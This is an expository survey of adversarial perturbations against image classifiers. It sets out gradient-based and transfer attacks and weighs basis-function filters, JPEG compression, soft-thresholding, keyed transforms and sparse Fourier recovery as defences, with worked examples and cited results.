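# Basis-function transforms and cryptographic ideas as defences against adversarial images

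## Adversarial images, basis functions and secret keys

An adversarial image is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly so that an image classifier gives the wrong answer. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. The classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that reads the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "tabby cat". In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a well-performing network mislabel a photograph.

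Two families of defence work on the image before or as it enters the network. One rewrites the image as a sum of simple patterns, drops or shrinks some of them and passes on what remains. The other borrows from cryptography, so the defender transforms the image with a secret key or relies on a computation that an attacker cannot finish in reasonable time. Researchers judge both by clean accuracy, the share of images the classifier gets right when nobody attacks it, and robust accuracy, the share it gets right under attack. A robust accuracy means little without knowing how large a perturbation the attacker could add, how they computed it and what they knew about the defence.

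### The size of a perturbation

A digital image is a list of numbers. Most files store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture, from a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. An ImageNet picture, from a set with 1,000 classes, has 150,528 numbers at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels.

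Write $x$ for the original image and $x' = x + \delta$ for the altered one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three usual measures of $\delta$:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \Big(\sum_i \delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0.$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which stays small when many values each move a little. The L0 norm counts how many values changed, regardless of how much. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change counts once.

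An attacker's budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest norm that a test allows for the change to an image. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to eight of its 255 steps, about 3 per cent of the range. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, while all the other values may move by as much. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) uses the same values. RobustBench's L2 ranking for CIFAR-10, which *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also used as a testbed, has a budget of 0.5. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are far from equivalent, because moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times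 the L2 budget.

Not everyone accepts these numbers as a fair test. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch nearly all the images that the benchmark's standard attack produces at that size. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm measures human perception perfectly. The usual reply is that a bounded norm at least makes the test well defined. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, add that a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail in the real world too.

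Some of the work on filters uses a relative measure instead. In *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) divide the L2 length of each perturbation by the L2 length of its image and average over the test set. A value of 0.08 means that the perturbations are, on average, 8 per cent as long as their images. Converting this value into an L∞ budget requires knowing the images.

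### How an attacker computes one

Small changes to an input can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain this with a single linear unit, which multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Random noise of the same size changes the output much less, since its effects on the output tend to cancel.

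For a whole network the attacker uses the loss $L(x, y)$, a number that rises as the network's output moves away from the correct label $y$. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss and how steeply. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

FGSM changes every value by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss. On MNIST, a set of grey-scale handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 produced error rates of 99.9 per cent for a simple linear classifier and 89.4 per cent for a deeper network.

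The gradient changes as the image changes, so several short steps usually do better than a long one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed image. PGD takes many small gradient-sign steps and pulls the image back within the budget after each one. Older papers call the iteration I-FGSM or the basic iterative method; PGD normally adds a random starting point.

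A defence's measured accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial images, a defence called adversarial training. The network classified 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly. At a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, its accuracy was 56.1 per cent under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around sample images and found that the final losses hardly differed. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out rare, isolated perturbations that do more damage.

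Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round. They fix the wrong class $t$ that the network should return and look for the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{with } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before it turns scores into probabilities. The method finds the smallest change that makes the chosen class outscore all the others. The constant $c$, set by binary search, balances the attack's success against the size of the change. The margin $\kappa$ sets how large a lead the chosen class must have. Finally, the attacker rounds the result to whole pixel values from 0 to 255. Rounding matters because the changes can be tiny. In one extreme ImageNet case, Carlini and Wagner altered only the lowest-order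 bit of each pixel. Their attacks beat defensive distillation on every image they tried, although this retraining method had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent.

Shaham and colleagues use an untargeted version of the attack, which accepts any wrong class, and set the margin $\kappa$ to zero. Nothing then drives the search beyond the border between two classes, so a filter that alters the image slightly may be enough to push it back across. To obtain stronger examples, they multiply the finished perturbation by a constant.

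### Attacks without access to the network

All three methods need the gradient, which requires the network's trained weights. An attacker without those weights can use a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a surrogate model and trying the resulting image on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) specifies that the attacker has full access to the surrogate and sends no queries to the target while building the image. Transfer attacks can work because models with different architectures, trained on different data, often make the same mistake on the same adversarial image.

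The strongest attack on the surrogate can transfer poorly to other networks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) built perturbations on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 99.6 per cent of the time but Inception-v3 only 17.7 per cent of the time. Single-step FGSM was much weaker on ResNet-50, at 49.2 per cent, but reached 32.8 per cent on Inception-v3. GRA, a more recent method designed for transfer, reached 81.9 per cent on Inception-v3. Resisting transferred I-FGSM images is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, because the undefended target might resist most of them too.

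Whether these attacks succeed also depends on how the surrogate was trained. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 86.0 per cent against seven-step PGD when the surrogate had the same design but ordinary training, and 64.2 per cent when the surrogate was adversarially trained in the same way. Across nine attacks and 181 models, Fenaux and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the surrogate and target are both defended or both undefended.

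In a query attack, the attacker submits chosen images to the target and uses its answers to adjust the perturbation, without access to its gradients. Score-based attacks use the numerical scores. For instance, an attacker can shift the image slightly one way and then the other, and compare the scores to estimate the slope that the gradient would have given. Decision-based attacks use only the label. A mixed strategy is to collect the target's labels for many chosen images, train a surrogate on them and transfer attacks from the surrogate to the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a chosen-plaintext attack on a cipher, in which the attacker picks messages and sees their encryptions. The obvious countermeasure is to limit the number of queries. Without a limit, neither a filter nor a key hides much from this attacker, because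 the target's answers already include the effects of both.

### An image as a sum of basis functions

The pixel values are one description of an image among many. Take $d$ patterns $b_1, \dots, b_d$, each the size of the image, and suppose that they are orthonormal: each has length 1, and any two are at right angles, so that multiplying them value by value and adding up gives zero. Then every image is a weighted sum of them,

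$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i\, b_i, \qquad z_i = \langle x, b_i\rangle, \qquad \|x\|_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2.$$

The weight $z_i$, called a coefficient, is the overlap between the image and pattern $i$. By the last equation, the squares of the coefficients add up to the squared length of the image, so dropping some coefficients reduces that squared length by exactly the sum of their squares.

An example with two pixels shows why this is useful. Suppose their values are 100 and 104, and the patterns are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which captures what the pixels share, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, which captures their difference. The coefficients are about 144.2 and −2.8. The first accounts for 99.96 per cent of the squared length, and dropping the second changes both pixels to 102, which hardly anyone would notice.

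Natural photographs behave like this pair on a larger scale. Neighbouring pixels mostly have similar values, because skies, walls and faces vary slowly and sharp edges take up little of the frame. Slowly varying patterns therefore get large coefficients, and most other patterns get small ones. Fourier waves suit smooth regions, while wavelets, which are short and confined to one place, describe an edge with fewer coefficients. Classifiers work surprisingly well without most of the remaining detail. When Shaham and colleagues reduced each picture to a wavelet approximation with a quarter of the original pixels and enlarged it again, accuracy on clean images fell only from 95.6 to 90.1 per cent, with no retraining.

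A basis-function filter is a preprocessing step that computes an image's coefficients, drops, shrinks or rounds some of them, and rebuilds the image. The images that can be built from the patterns it keeps form the retained subspace. A perturbation has the same L2 length in pixels as in coefficients, but not the same L∞ size. Changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 in the same direction produces a single coefficient of about 1.74 on the constant pattern, so a tight limit per pixel still allows a large change to one smooth pattern.

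### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, give the modern form, which is that security must not rest on the secrecy of any part other than the key. The rule exists because many people see an algorithm and replacing it is slow and expensive, whereas a key is short and its owner can change it.

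Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, applied the principle to image classifiers. They used a secret key to choose a transform, which they applied to images before they entered the network, both in training and in use. In their experiments, the transform reordered the pixels. They hold that no algorithm without a secret can be secure, and that defences against an attacker who knows everything will rarely be of practical use. Adversarial training is a partial counterexample, since Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45.8 per cent accuracy with nothing hidden, though this is still far from secure.

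The analogy with ciphers is imperfect because the recipient of an encrypted message decrypts it, whereas a keyed classifier learns from transformed images and never turns them back. Its weights therefore depend on the key, and changing the key means retraining the network. AprilPyone and Kiya accept this requirement and assert that nobody can extract the key from the model.

A filter has no key, so by Kerckhoffs's standard it must withstand an attacker who knows exactly what it does. Hiding the filter may still help, since Fenaux and colleagues found in a game-theoretic analysis that merely disclosing whether a model is defended can weaken it. But secrecy helps only until the attacker discovers or guesses the filter, and there are few enough common filters to try them all.

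### Three attackers under many labels

Most of the experiments involve one of three types of attacker. An unaware attacker does not know that a defence is in place, but may have the network's weights. An informed attacker knows the whole defence, including any key, and can compute it. A keyless attacker knows the algorithm but not the key. For keyless attackers, it also matters whether they have the trained weights.

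The papers use the terms white-box, gray-box and black-box inconsistently, especially for defended networks. Even for undefended networks, Wang and colleagues count transfer attacks as black-box, while Fenaux and colleagues use that term only for query attacks.

| Work | Label | What the attacker has | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaham and colleagues | black-box | a surrogate network; no knowledge of the filter | unaware, without weights |
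| Shaham and colleagues | gray-box | the network's gradients; no knowledge of the filter | unaware, with weights |
| Shaham and colleagues | white-box | the gradients and full knowledge of the filter | informed |
| Taran and colleagues | gray-box | architecture, data and output labels; no key or internal variables | keyless, without weights |
| AprilPyone and Kiya | black-box | the protected model's outputs; no key | keyless, without weights |
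| AprilPyone and Kiya | white-box | weights and algorithm; no key | keyless, with weights |

"Gray-box" has almost opposite meanings in the two 2018 papers. Shaham and colleagues' attacker has the network but does not know about the defence, while Taran and colleagues' attacker understands the defence but cannot see inside the running system. Taran and colleagues' set-up also keeps more secret than Kerckhoffs's principle allows. They justify this by supposing that the classifier runs on a protected server or a special chip, and they admit that an attacker who saw the output of the keyed transform could easily discover the key or train a substitute for the transform. AprilPyone and Kiya's white-box attacker has everything except the key, which is closer to the principle.

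The label "white-box" can mislead a reader who compares results across papers, because it covers attackers with different knowledge. AprilPyone and Kiya report 91.48 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box PGD at 8/255, about twice the 45.8 per cent that Mądry and colleagues report at the same budget. Mądry and colleagues' attacker computed the true gradient of the complete system, whereas AprilPyone and Kiya's attacker ran PGD through the defence with a substitute for the real key.

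## How basis-function filters remove part of a perturbation

The effect of a basis-function filter on an adversarial perturbation depends on how the filter changes the coefficients. Fourier low-pass filters, coarse wavelet approximations and projections onto principal components that the defender computed in advance are all linear, so filtering the sum of two images gives the sum of the filtered images. Soft-thresholding and the rounding inside JPEG are nonlinear because they treat a coefficient differently according to its size.

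### What a projection removes

Suppose a filter keeps $r$ out of $d$ orthonormal patterns. Write these as the columns of a matrix $V$. The filter computes the coefficients $V^{T}x$ and rebuilds the image from them:

$$Px = VV^{T}x.$$

This is an orthogonal projection, which returns the image in the retained subspace that lies closest to $x$. Applied to an attacked image, it gives

$$P(x+\delta) = Px + P\delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_2^2 = \|P\delta\|_2^2 + \|(I-P)\delta\|_2^2.$$

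The classifier receives the filtered original plus $P\delta$, the part of the perturbation that lies in the retained subspace. The filter removes the rest of $\delta$ but does not weaken $P\delta$. Applying the filter again changes nothing, because $P^2 = P$.

How much this helps depends on the direction of $\delta$. If $\delta$ is random noise that is equally strong in all directions, the projection keeps on average a share $r/d$ of its squared length, so a filter that keeps a tenth of the patterns removes on average nine tenths of the squared length. If an attacker chooses $\delta$, the projection can keep any share from 0 to 1.

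Take a picture of four pixels with values (100, 100, 60, 60). The Haar basis, the simplest wavelet basis, describes it through averages and differences of neighbours:

$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1,1,1,1), \quad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1,1,-1,-1), \quad b_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1,0,0), \quad b_4 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,0,1,-1).$$

The picture's coefficients are 160, 40, 0 and 0. The patterns $b_3$ and $b_4$ carry the level-1 details, which are the differences within each pair of neighbours. Dropping their coefficients replaces every pixel by the average of its pair. This leaves the clean picture unchanged, but it can remove one perturbation and keep another that is equally large.

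| Perturbation | Its coefficients | Attacked picture | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2, 2, −2) | 0, 0, 2.83, 2.83 | (102, 98, 62, 58) | (100, 100, 60, 60) |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 0, 4, 0, 0 | (102, 102, 58, 58) | (102, 102, 58, 58) |

Both perturbations change every pixel by 2 and have an L2 length of 4. The filter removes (2, −2, 2, −2) but leaves (2, 2, −2, −2) unchanged, because the second only increases the contrast of an edge already in the picture. No one could tell from the four pixel values alone that (102, 102, 58, 58) had been tampered with.

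### Low-pass filters, principal components and coarse wavelets

A Fourier low-pass filter writes the image as a sum of waves and keeps the slow ones. For an image of $N_1 \times N_2$ pixels, with $\mathbf n$ standing for a pixel's position and $\mathbf k$ for a wave's frequency in the two directions, the steps are

$$X_{\mathbf k} = \sum_{\mathbf n} x_{\mathbf n}\, e^{-2\pi i \langle \mathbf k,\, \mathbf n/\mathbf N\rangle}, \qquad X'_{\mathbf k} = M_{\mathbf k} X_{\mathbf k}, \qquad x' = \text{inverse transform of } X'.$$

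The mask $M$ is near 1 for low frequencies and near 0 for high ones. Shaham and colleagues applied a disc of radius 65, centred on frequency zero, to each colour channel separately. On a 299 × 299 image, the standard input size of their Inception-v3 network, the disc covers about 15 per cent of the coefficients. If the mask contains only ones and zeros, the filter is a projection. With a soft-edged mask, the filter is still linear, but it weakens some waves without deleting them. Where $M_{\mathbf k} = 0.5$, half of the perturbation's amplitude at that frequency gets through.

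Principal component analysis (PCA) derives its patterns from data instead of fixing them in advance. Let $X$ be a matrix whose $n$ rows are data points, and $\bar X$ the matrix that repeats their mean. The filter takes the $k$ leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are the directions in which the data vary most, as the columns of $U$:

$$\tfrac{1}{n}(X-\bar X)^{T}(X-\bar X) \;\longrightarrow\; U, \qquad X_{\text{pca}} = XUU^{T}.$$

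The filter's behaviour depends on what the rows of $X$ are. In the dataset version, which several earlier defences used, each row is a whole training image. The defender computes $U$ before any attack, so the filter is a fixed projection and behaves like the Haar example. Shaham and colleagues instead computed the components separately for each image. In their per-image version, the rows of $X$ are the image's pixel rows, and the filter keeps 36 components. In their patchwise version, each row is a 13 × 13 pixel patch of the image, written as 169 numbers, and the filter keeps 13 components.

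If the components are computed from the incoming picture, which already contains the perturbation, $U$ depends on $\delta$. The filter is then no longer linear, and its possible outputs do not form a subspace, because the sum of two pictures with 36 components each can have 72. The attacker can also exploit this dependence with a perturbation that repeats one pattern across the rows. If the pattern's strength varies enough from row to row, it can displace the weakest of the 36 components and pass through the filter.

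Wavelets are scaled and shifted copies of one short pattern $\psi$, and an image $f$ is a sum of them:

$$f = \sum_{k}\sum_{b} \langle f, \psi_{k,b}\rangle\, \psi_{k,b}, \qquad \psi_{k,b}(x) = 2^{k/2}\,\psi\big(2^{k/2}(x-b)\big).$$

Here $k$ sets the width of the copy and $b$ its position. A coarse approximation leaves out the narrowest copies. Leaving out one level of detail reduces the picture to a quarter of its pixels, leaving out two reduces it to a sixteenth, and so on. With two-dimensional Haar wavelets, leaving out one level averages each 2 × 2 block. This erases any perturbation that sums to zero within each block and preserves any that changes all four pixels in a block by the same amount.

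The wavelet filter that Shaham and colleagues tested departs from this scheme in two ways. Their wavelet, bior3.1, is not orthonormal and uses one set of patterns to compute coefficients and another to rebuild the image. They also enlarged the reduced picture by bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves through neighbouring pixels, instead of inverting the transform. Both steps are linear, so the filter still acts on the perturbation independently of the image. But the perturbation's squared length no longer divides exactly between the parts kept and removed, and the filter can lengthen some perturbations slightly.

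Low-pass filters and coarse approximations keep the broad patterns, where a limit per pixel allows the largest changes. A Haar wavelet that covers $2^j \times 2^j$ pixels has the value $\pm 2^{-j}$ at each of them, so an attacker who may move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ can change its coefficient by

$$4^{j} \cdot 2^{-j} \cdot \varepsilon = 2^{j}\varepsilon.$$

With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, this comes to 16 for the narrowest wavelets and 256 for one that covers 32 × 32 pixels. A perturbation made only of broad patterns can therefore use the whole budget. The attacker still loses some choice of direction, which helps the defence to the extent that the classifier was sensitive to the patterns the filter removes.

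### Soft-thresholding

Soft-thresholding makes no fixed choice of patterns. It computes the wavelet coefficients, pulls each of them towards zero by a threshold $t$, sets to zero those that were smaller than $t$, and inverts the transform. The rule for a coefficient $c$ is

$$\eta_t(c) = \mathrm{sgn}(c)\,\max(0, |c|-t), \qquad t = \sigma\sqrt{2\log n},$$

where $n$ is the number of coefficients and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. For one colour channel of a 224 × 224 picture, $n$ is 50,176 and the threshold is about $4.65\sigma$. The statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone chose this value because the largest of $n$ independent Gaussian numbers stays below it with a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ grows. A coefficient that contains only noise therefore almost always becomes zero. *Extreme Value Analysis of Empirical Frame Coefficients* (2012) describes any choice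 of threshold as a trade-off, since a larger one removes more of the noise but also parts of the signal.

Suppose an attacker adds $d$ to a coefficient $c$. If $c$ and $c + d$ both lie between $-t$ and $t$, soft-thresholding sets both to zero and removes the perturbation. If both lie above $t$, the outputs are $c - t$ and $c + d - t$, which still differ by $d$. If $d$ moves the coefficient across the threshold, part of $d$ remains. Soft-thresholding never widens the gap between two values, so in an orthonormal basis it cannot increase a perturbation's Euclidean norm. But it protects only where the image's own coefficients are small. At an edge, even narrow wavelets have large coefficients, and a perturbation to those coefficients passes through unchanged.

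### JPEG compression

Compressing an image as a JPEG file and opening it again also acts as a filter. Shaham and colleagues break the compression into five steps:

1. Convert red, green and blue into one luminance channel, which holds brightness, and two chrominance channels, which hold colour.
2. Reduce the resolution of the chrominance channels.
3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to every block.
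4. Divide each coefficient by a constant and round the result to the nearest whole number.
5. Store the whole numbers with lossless compression.

The DCT writes a block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns, from a uniform grey to a fine checkerboard. For a block with pixel values $x_{ij}$, the coefficient at frequencies $u$ and $v$ is

$$c_{uv} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,a_u a_v \sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7} x_{ij}\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16},$$

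with $a_0 = 1/\sqrt2$ and all other $a_u = 1$. Opening the file multiplies the stored whole number by the same constant $q$, so a coefficient $c$ comes back as

$$Q(c) = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q).$$

Step 5 has no effect on a perturbation, because the decoder recovers the same whole numbers. The colour conversion and the DCT are reversible apart from small rounding errors. Information is lost mainly in step 4, and also in step 2, which acts as a coarse approximation of the colour channels. A lower quality setting makes the constants in step 4 larger, so at low settings many high-frequency coefficients round to zero. Shaham and colleagues set the quality to 23 per cent.

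Rounding can absorb a perturbation or magnify it. Let the constant be 10. A coefficient of 47 becomes 4.7 after division, rounds to 5 and comes back as 50. If an attacker adds 2, the coefficient is 49 and again comes back as 50, so the perturbation has no effect. A coefficient of 44 comes back as 40, but with 2 added it is 46 and comes back as 50. The change of 2 has turned into a change of 10. Next to soft-thresholding with a threshold of 10, the outputs are as follows:

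| Coefficient, without and with the added 2 | Soft-thresholding, $t = 10$ | JPEG rounding, $q = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 47, 49 | 37, 39 | 50, 50 |
| 44, 46 | 34, 36 | 40, 50 |
| 9, 11 | 0, 1 | 10, 10 |
| 2, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Rounding does not weaken perturbations in general, although it does in the first row. Suppose a coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of $q$. A perturbation $d$ smaller than $q$ then pushes it over a rounding border with probability $d/q$, which changes the output by $q$. The average change is $q \cdot d/q = d$, the same as without rounding. The average squared change is $qd$, which is 20 in the example, compared with 4 without rounding. Rounding therefore helps mostly with small coefficients that become zero with or without the perturbation. An attacker who knows the constants can also look for coefficients like 44, which are just below a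 border.

Rounding also cannot absorb changes larger than its step. Brightening all 64 pixels of a block by 2 adds 16 to the coefficient of the uniform pattern, because that pattern has the value 1/8 at every pixel. If the step is 10, the rounded coefficient changes by 10 or 20.

### Donoho's theorem and the opponent it leaves out

Soft-thresholding comes with a mathematical guarantee, which makes it tempting as a defence. Donoho (1995), in *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding*, supposes that someone measures an unknown function $f$ at $n$ points and that each measurement contains independent Gaussian noise:

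$$d_i = f(t_i) + \sigma z_i, \qquad z_i \sim N(0,1).$$

He proves two things about the function $\hat f$ that soft-thresholding returns. With a probability that approaches 1, $\hat f$ is at least as smooth as $f$, up to a constant factor, under a wide range of definitions of smoothness. Its mean squared error also comes close to the minimax error. To define that error, take each possible method of estimation, find the function in a given class on which it does worst, and choose the method whose worst case is mildest. For every class $\mathcal F$ in a broad family, there is a constant $C$ such that

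$$\sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f - f\|^2 \;\le\; C \log n \cdot \inf_{\tilde f}\, \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde f - f\|^2.$$

Shaham and colleagues summarise this as min-max optimality, but the theorem allows the error to exceed the min-max optimum by a factor that grows with $\log n$. In the simplified model used in the proof, where the noise falls directly on the coefficients, Donoho puts the factor at $4.44 \log n$, which is about 48 for 50,176 coefficients. The achievement was a simple rule that comes this close to the optimum for so many classes at once, without the user having to know how smooth $f$ is.

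The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random noise, so the theorem does not cover adversarial perturbations, which an attacker chooses. Independent noise spreads evenly over all coefficients. If 1 per cent of an image's coefficients exceed the threshold, about 1 per cent of the noise's squared length falls on them, and soft-thresholding can remove nearly all the rest. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into that 1 per cent. *Wavelet thresholding for nonnecessarily Gaussian noise* (2005) reviews extensions to non-Gaussian noise in which soft-thresholding reaches the same rate of error as in the Gaussian case, but all of them still require the noise to be random.

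Donoho does consider an opponent, as a step in the proof. In that part of the paper, the data are $y_i = \theta_i + \Delta u_i$, where $\theta_i$ is a true coefficient and a "clever opponent" picks every $u_i$ between −1 and 1 to do the most damage. The defender knows $\Delta$ and uses it as the threshold. Donoho shows that the worst total squared error is then

$$\sum_i \min(\theta_i^2,\, 4\Delta^2),$$

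and that no other method can guarantee less than a quarter of the largest such error over the class of signals. This result does concern chosen noise, yet it promises little to a classifier. Let a true coefficient be 100 and $\Delta$ be 5. The opponent lowers the coefficient to 95, soft-thresholding lowers it by another 5, and the result is 90. The error is twice what the opponent introduced. A method can be close to the best available while the best available leaves the damage in place, and on large coefficients no method can do much about it.

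The limits on the perturbation also differ. Donoho's opponent has the same limit $\Delta$ for every wavelet coefficient, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps can add 16 to some coefficients and 256 to others. The theorem is also about squared distance, and a small distance from the original does not guarantee the right label, because adversarial perturbations are small to begin with.

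### Sparse Fourier recovery against a few corrupted pixels

*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) gives a guarantee for one type of attack, in which the attacker may change at most $t$ pixels, each by any amount. The guarantee holds against even the worst such attack. This limit, called an L0 budget, suits attacks such as stickers on road signs or the patterned glasses that fool face recognition.

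Simply keeping the $k$ largest Fourier or cosine coefficients would not work here. If an attacker makes one pixel enormously bright, the change spreads over all the waves and soon dominates the largest coefficients. Bafna and colleagues therefore estimate the picture and the damage together. They write the attacked picture as $y = x + e$, where $e$ is zero except at $t$ unknown pixels, and $\hat x = Fx$ for the coefficients of the clean picture. Their algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, starts with both estimates at zero and repeats

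$$\hat x^{(i+1)} = \big(F(y - e^{(i)})\big)_{h(k)}, \qquad e^{(i+1)} = \big(y - F^{-1}\hat x^{(i)}\big)_{h(t)}.$$

The subscript $h(k)$ means "keep the $k$ largest entries and set the others to zero". Each round subtracts the current estimate of the damage and keeps the $k$ strongest waves of what remains. It also subtracts the current estimate of the picture and treats the $t$ pixels that deviate most as damage.

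The two parts come apart because of an uncertainty principle. A picture made of $k$ waves cannot concentrate on a few pixels: any $t$ pixels hold at most a share $ckt/n$ of its squared length, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $c$ a small constant that depends on the transform. If that share is small, no combination of $k$ waves looks like $t$ corrupted pixels. After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of $\|x\| + \|e\|$, the theorem guarantees

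$$\|\hat x^{(T)} - \hat x_{h(k)}\|_2 = O\Big(\sqrt{kt/n}\;\|\hat x_{t(k)}\|_2\Big),$$

where $\hat x_{t(k)}$ contains the coefficients of the clean picture outside its $k$ largest. A brighter corruption costs more rounds but does not loosen the bound. If the clean picture consists of exactly $k$ waves, the right-hand side is zero and the recovery becomes exact as the rounds continue.

The guarantee holds only if the defender has an upper limit on the number of corrupted pixels and every pattern in the basis spreads over the whole picture, with entries of order $1/\sqrt n$. Fourier and cosine waves meet this second condition, but the narrowest Haar wavelets break it, since a pattern confined to four pixels looks just like damage to four pixels. Bafna and colleagues nevertheless remark that their techniques extend to wavelets. The number of corrupted pixels must also be at most of order $n/k$.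 Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, noticed that this last requirement appears in a lemma of the proof but is missing from the theorem.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook also work out the constants, and these show how narrow the guarantee is. Their version of the bound requires

$$27\,c\,kt < n,$$

with $c = 1$ for the Fourier transform and $c = 4$ for the two-dimensional cosine transform. Bafna and colleagues kept 40 cosine coefficients of MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels. Even with $c = 1$, the condition gives $t < 0.73$, so it does not cover a single corrupted pixel. Larger pictures would not help by themselves, because only the share $k/n$ matters. To cover 15 corrupted pixels, the picture would have to get by with fewer than one in 405 of its coefficients. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so the algorithm may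 well work beyond it, but there only experiments can tell.

Bafna and colleagues point out that no algorithm could guarantee similarly good recovery of the coefficients under an L∞ budget, which lets an attacker change every pixel a little. The four-pixel example shows why, since a faint, broad perturbation turns one plausible picture into another, and an algorithm cannot tell the attacked picture from an unaltered one. Dhaliwal and Hambrook prove bounds for L2 and L∞ noise with other recovery algorithms, but the permitted error grows with the noise. For a perturbation of L2 length at most $\eta$, their bound on the error is $6\eta$, although leaving the attacked picture alone already keeps the error within $\eta$.

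Bafna and colleagues trained a small network on pictures reduced to their strongest cosine coefficients, 40 for MNIST and 35 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They then attacked the network and ran the recovery algorithm on the attacked pictures. They used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which picks out the pixels with the most influence on the chosen wrong class, and Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which looks for the smallest set of pixels that changes the network's classification. For the L0 attack, they assumed the defender knew how many pixels had changed in each picture.

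| Attack | Clean accuracy | Attacked | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, JSMA, 30 pixels | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| MNIST, JSMA, 55 pixels | 98.7% | 31.1% | 77.7% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner L0 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA, 30 pixels | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner L0 | 87.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |

Bafna and colleagues also tried a printed-style patch that makes classifiers label a picture as a toaster. On a 224 × 224 picture the patch is about 80 pixels across, which is far too large for the theorem to apply, and pictures of that size need too many waves. They therefore searched for the patch. They assumed in turn that each square block contained all the damage, and kept the reconstruction with the sparsest remainder. On 700 ImageNet pictures, the patch cut accuracy from 76.4 to 12.0 per cent, and the search raised it to 59.7 per cent.

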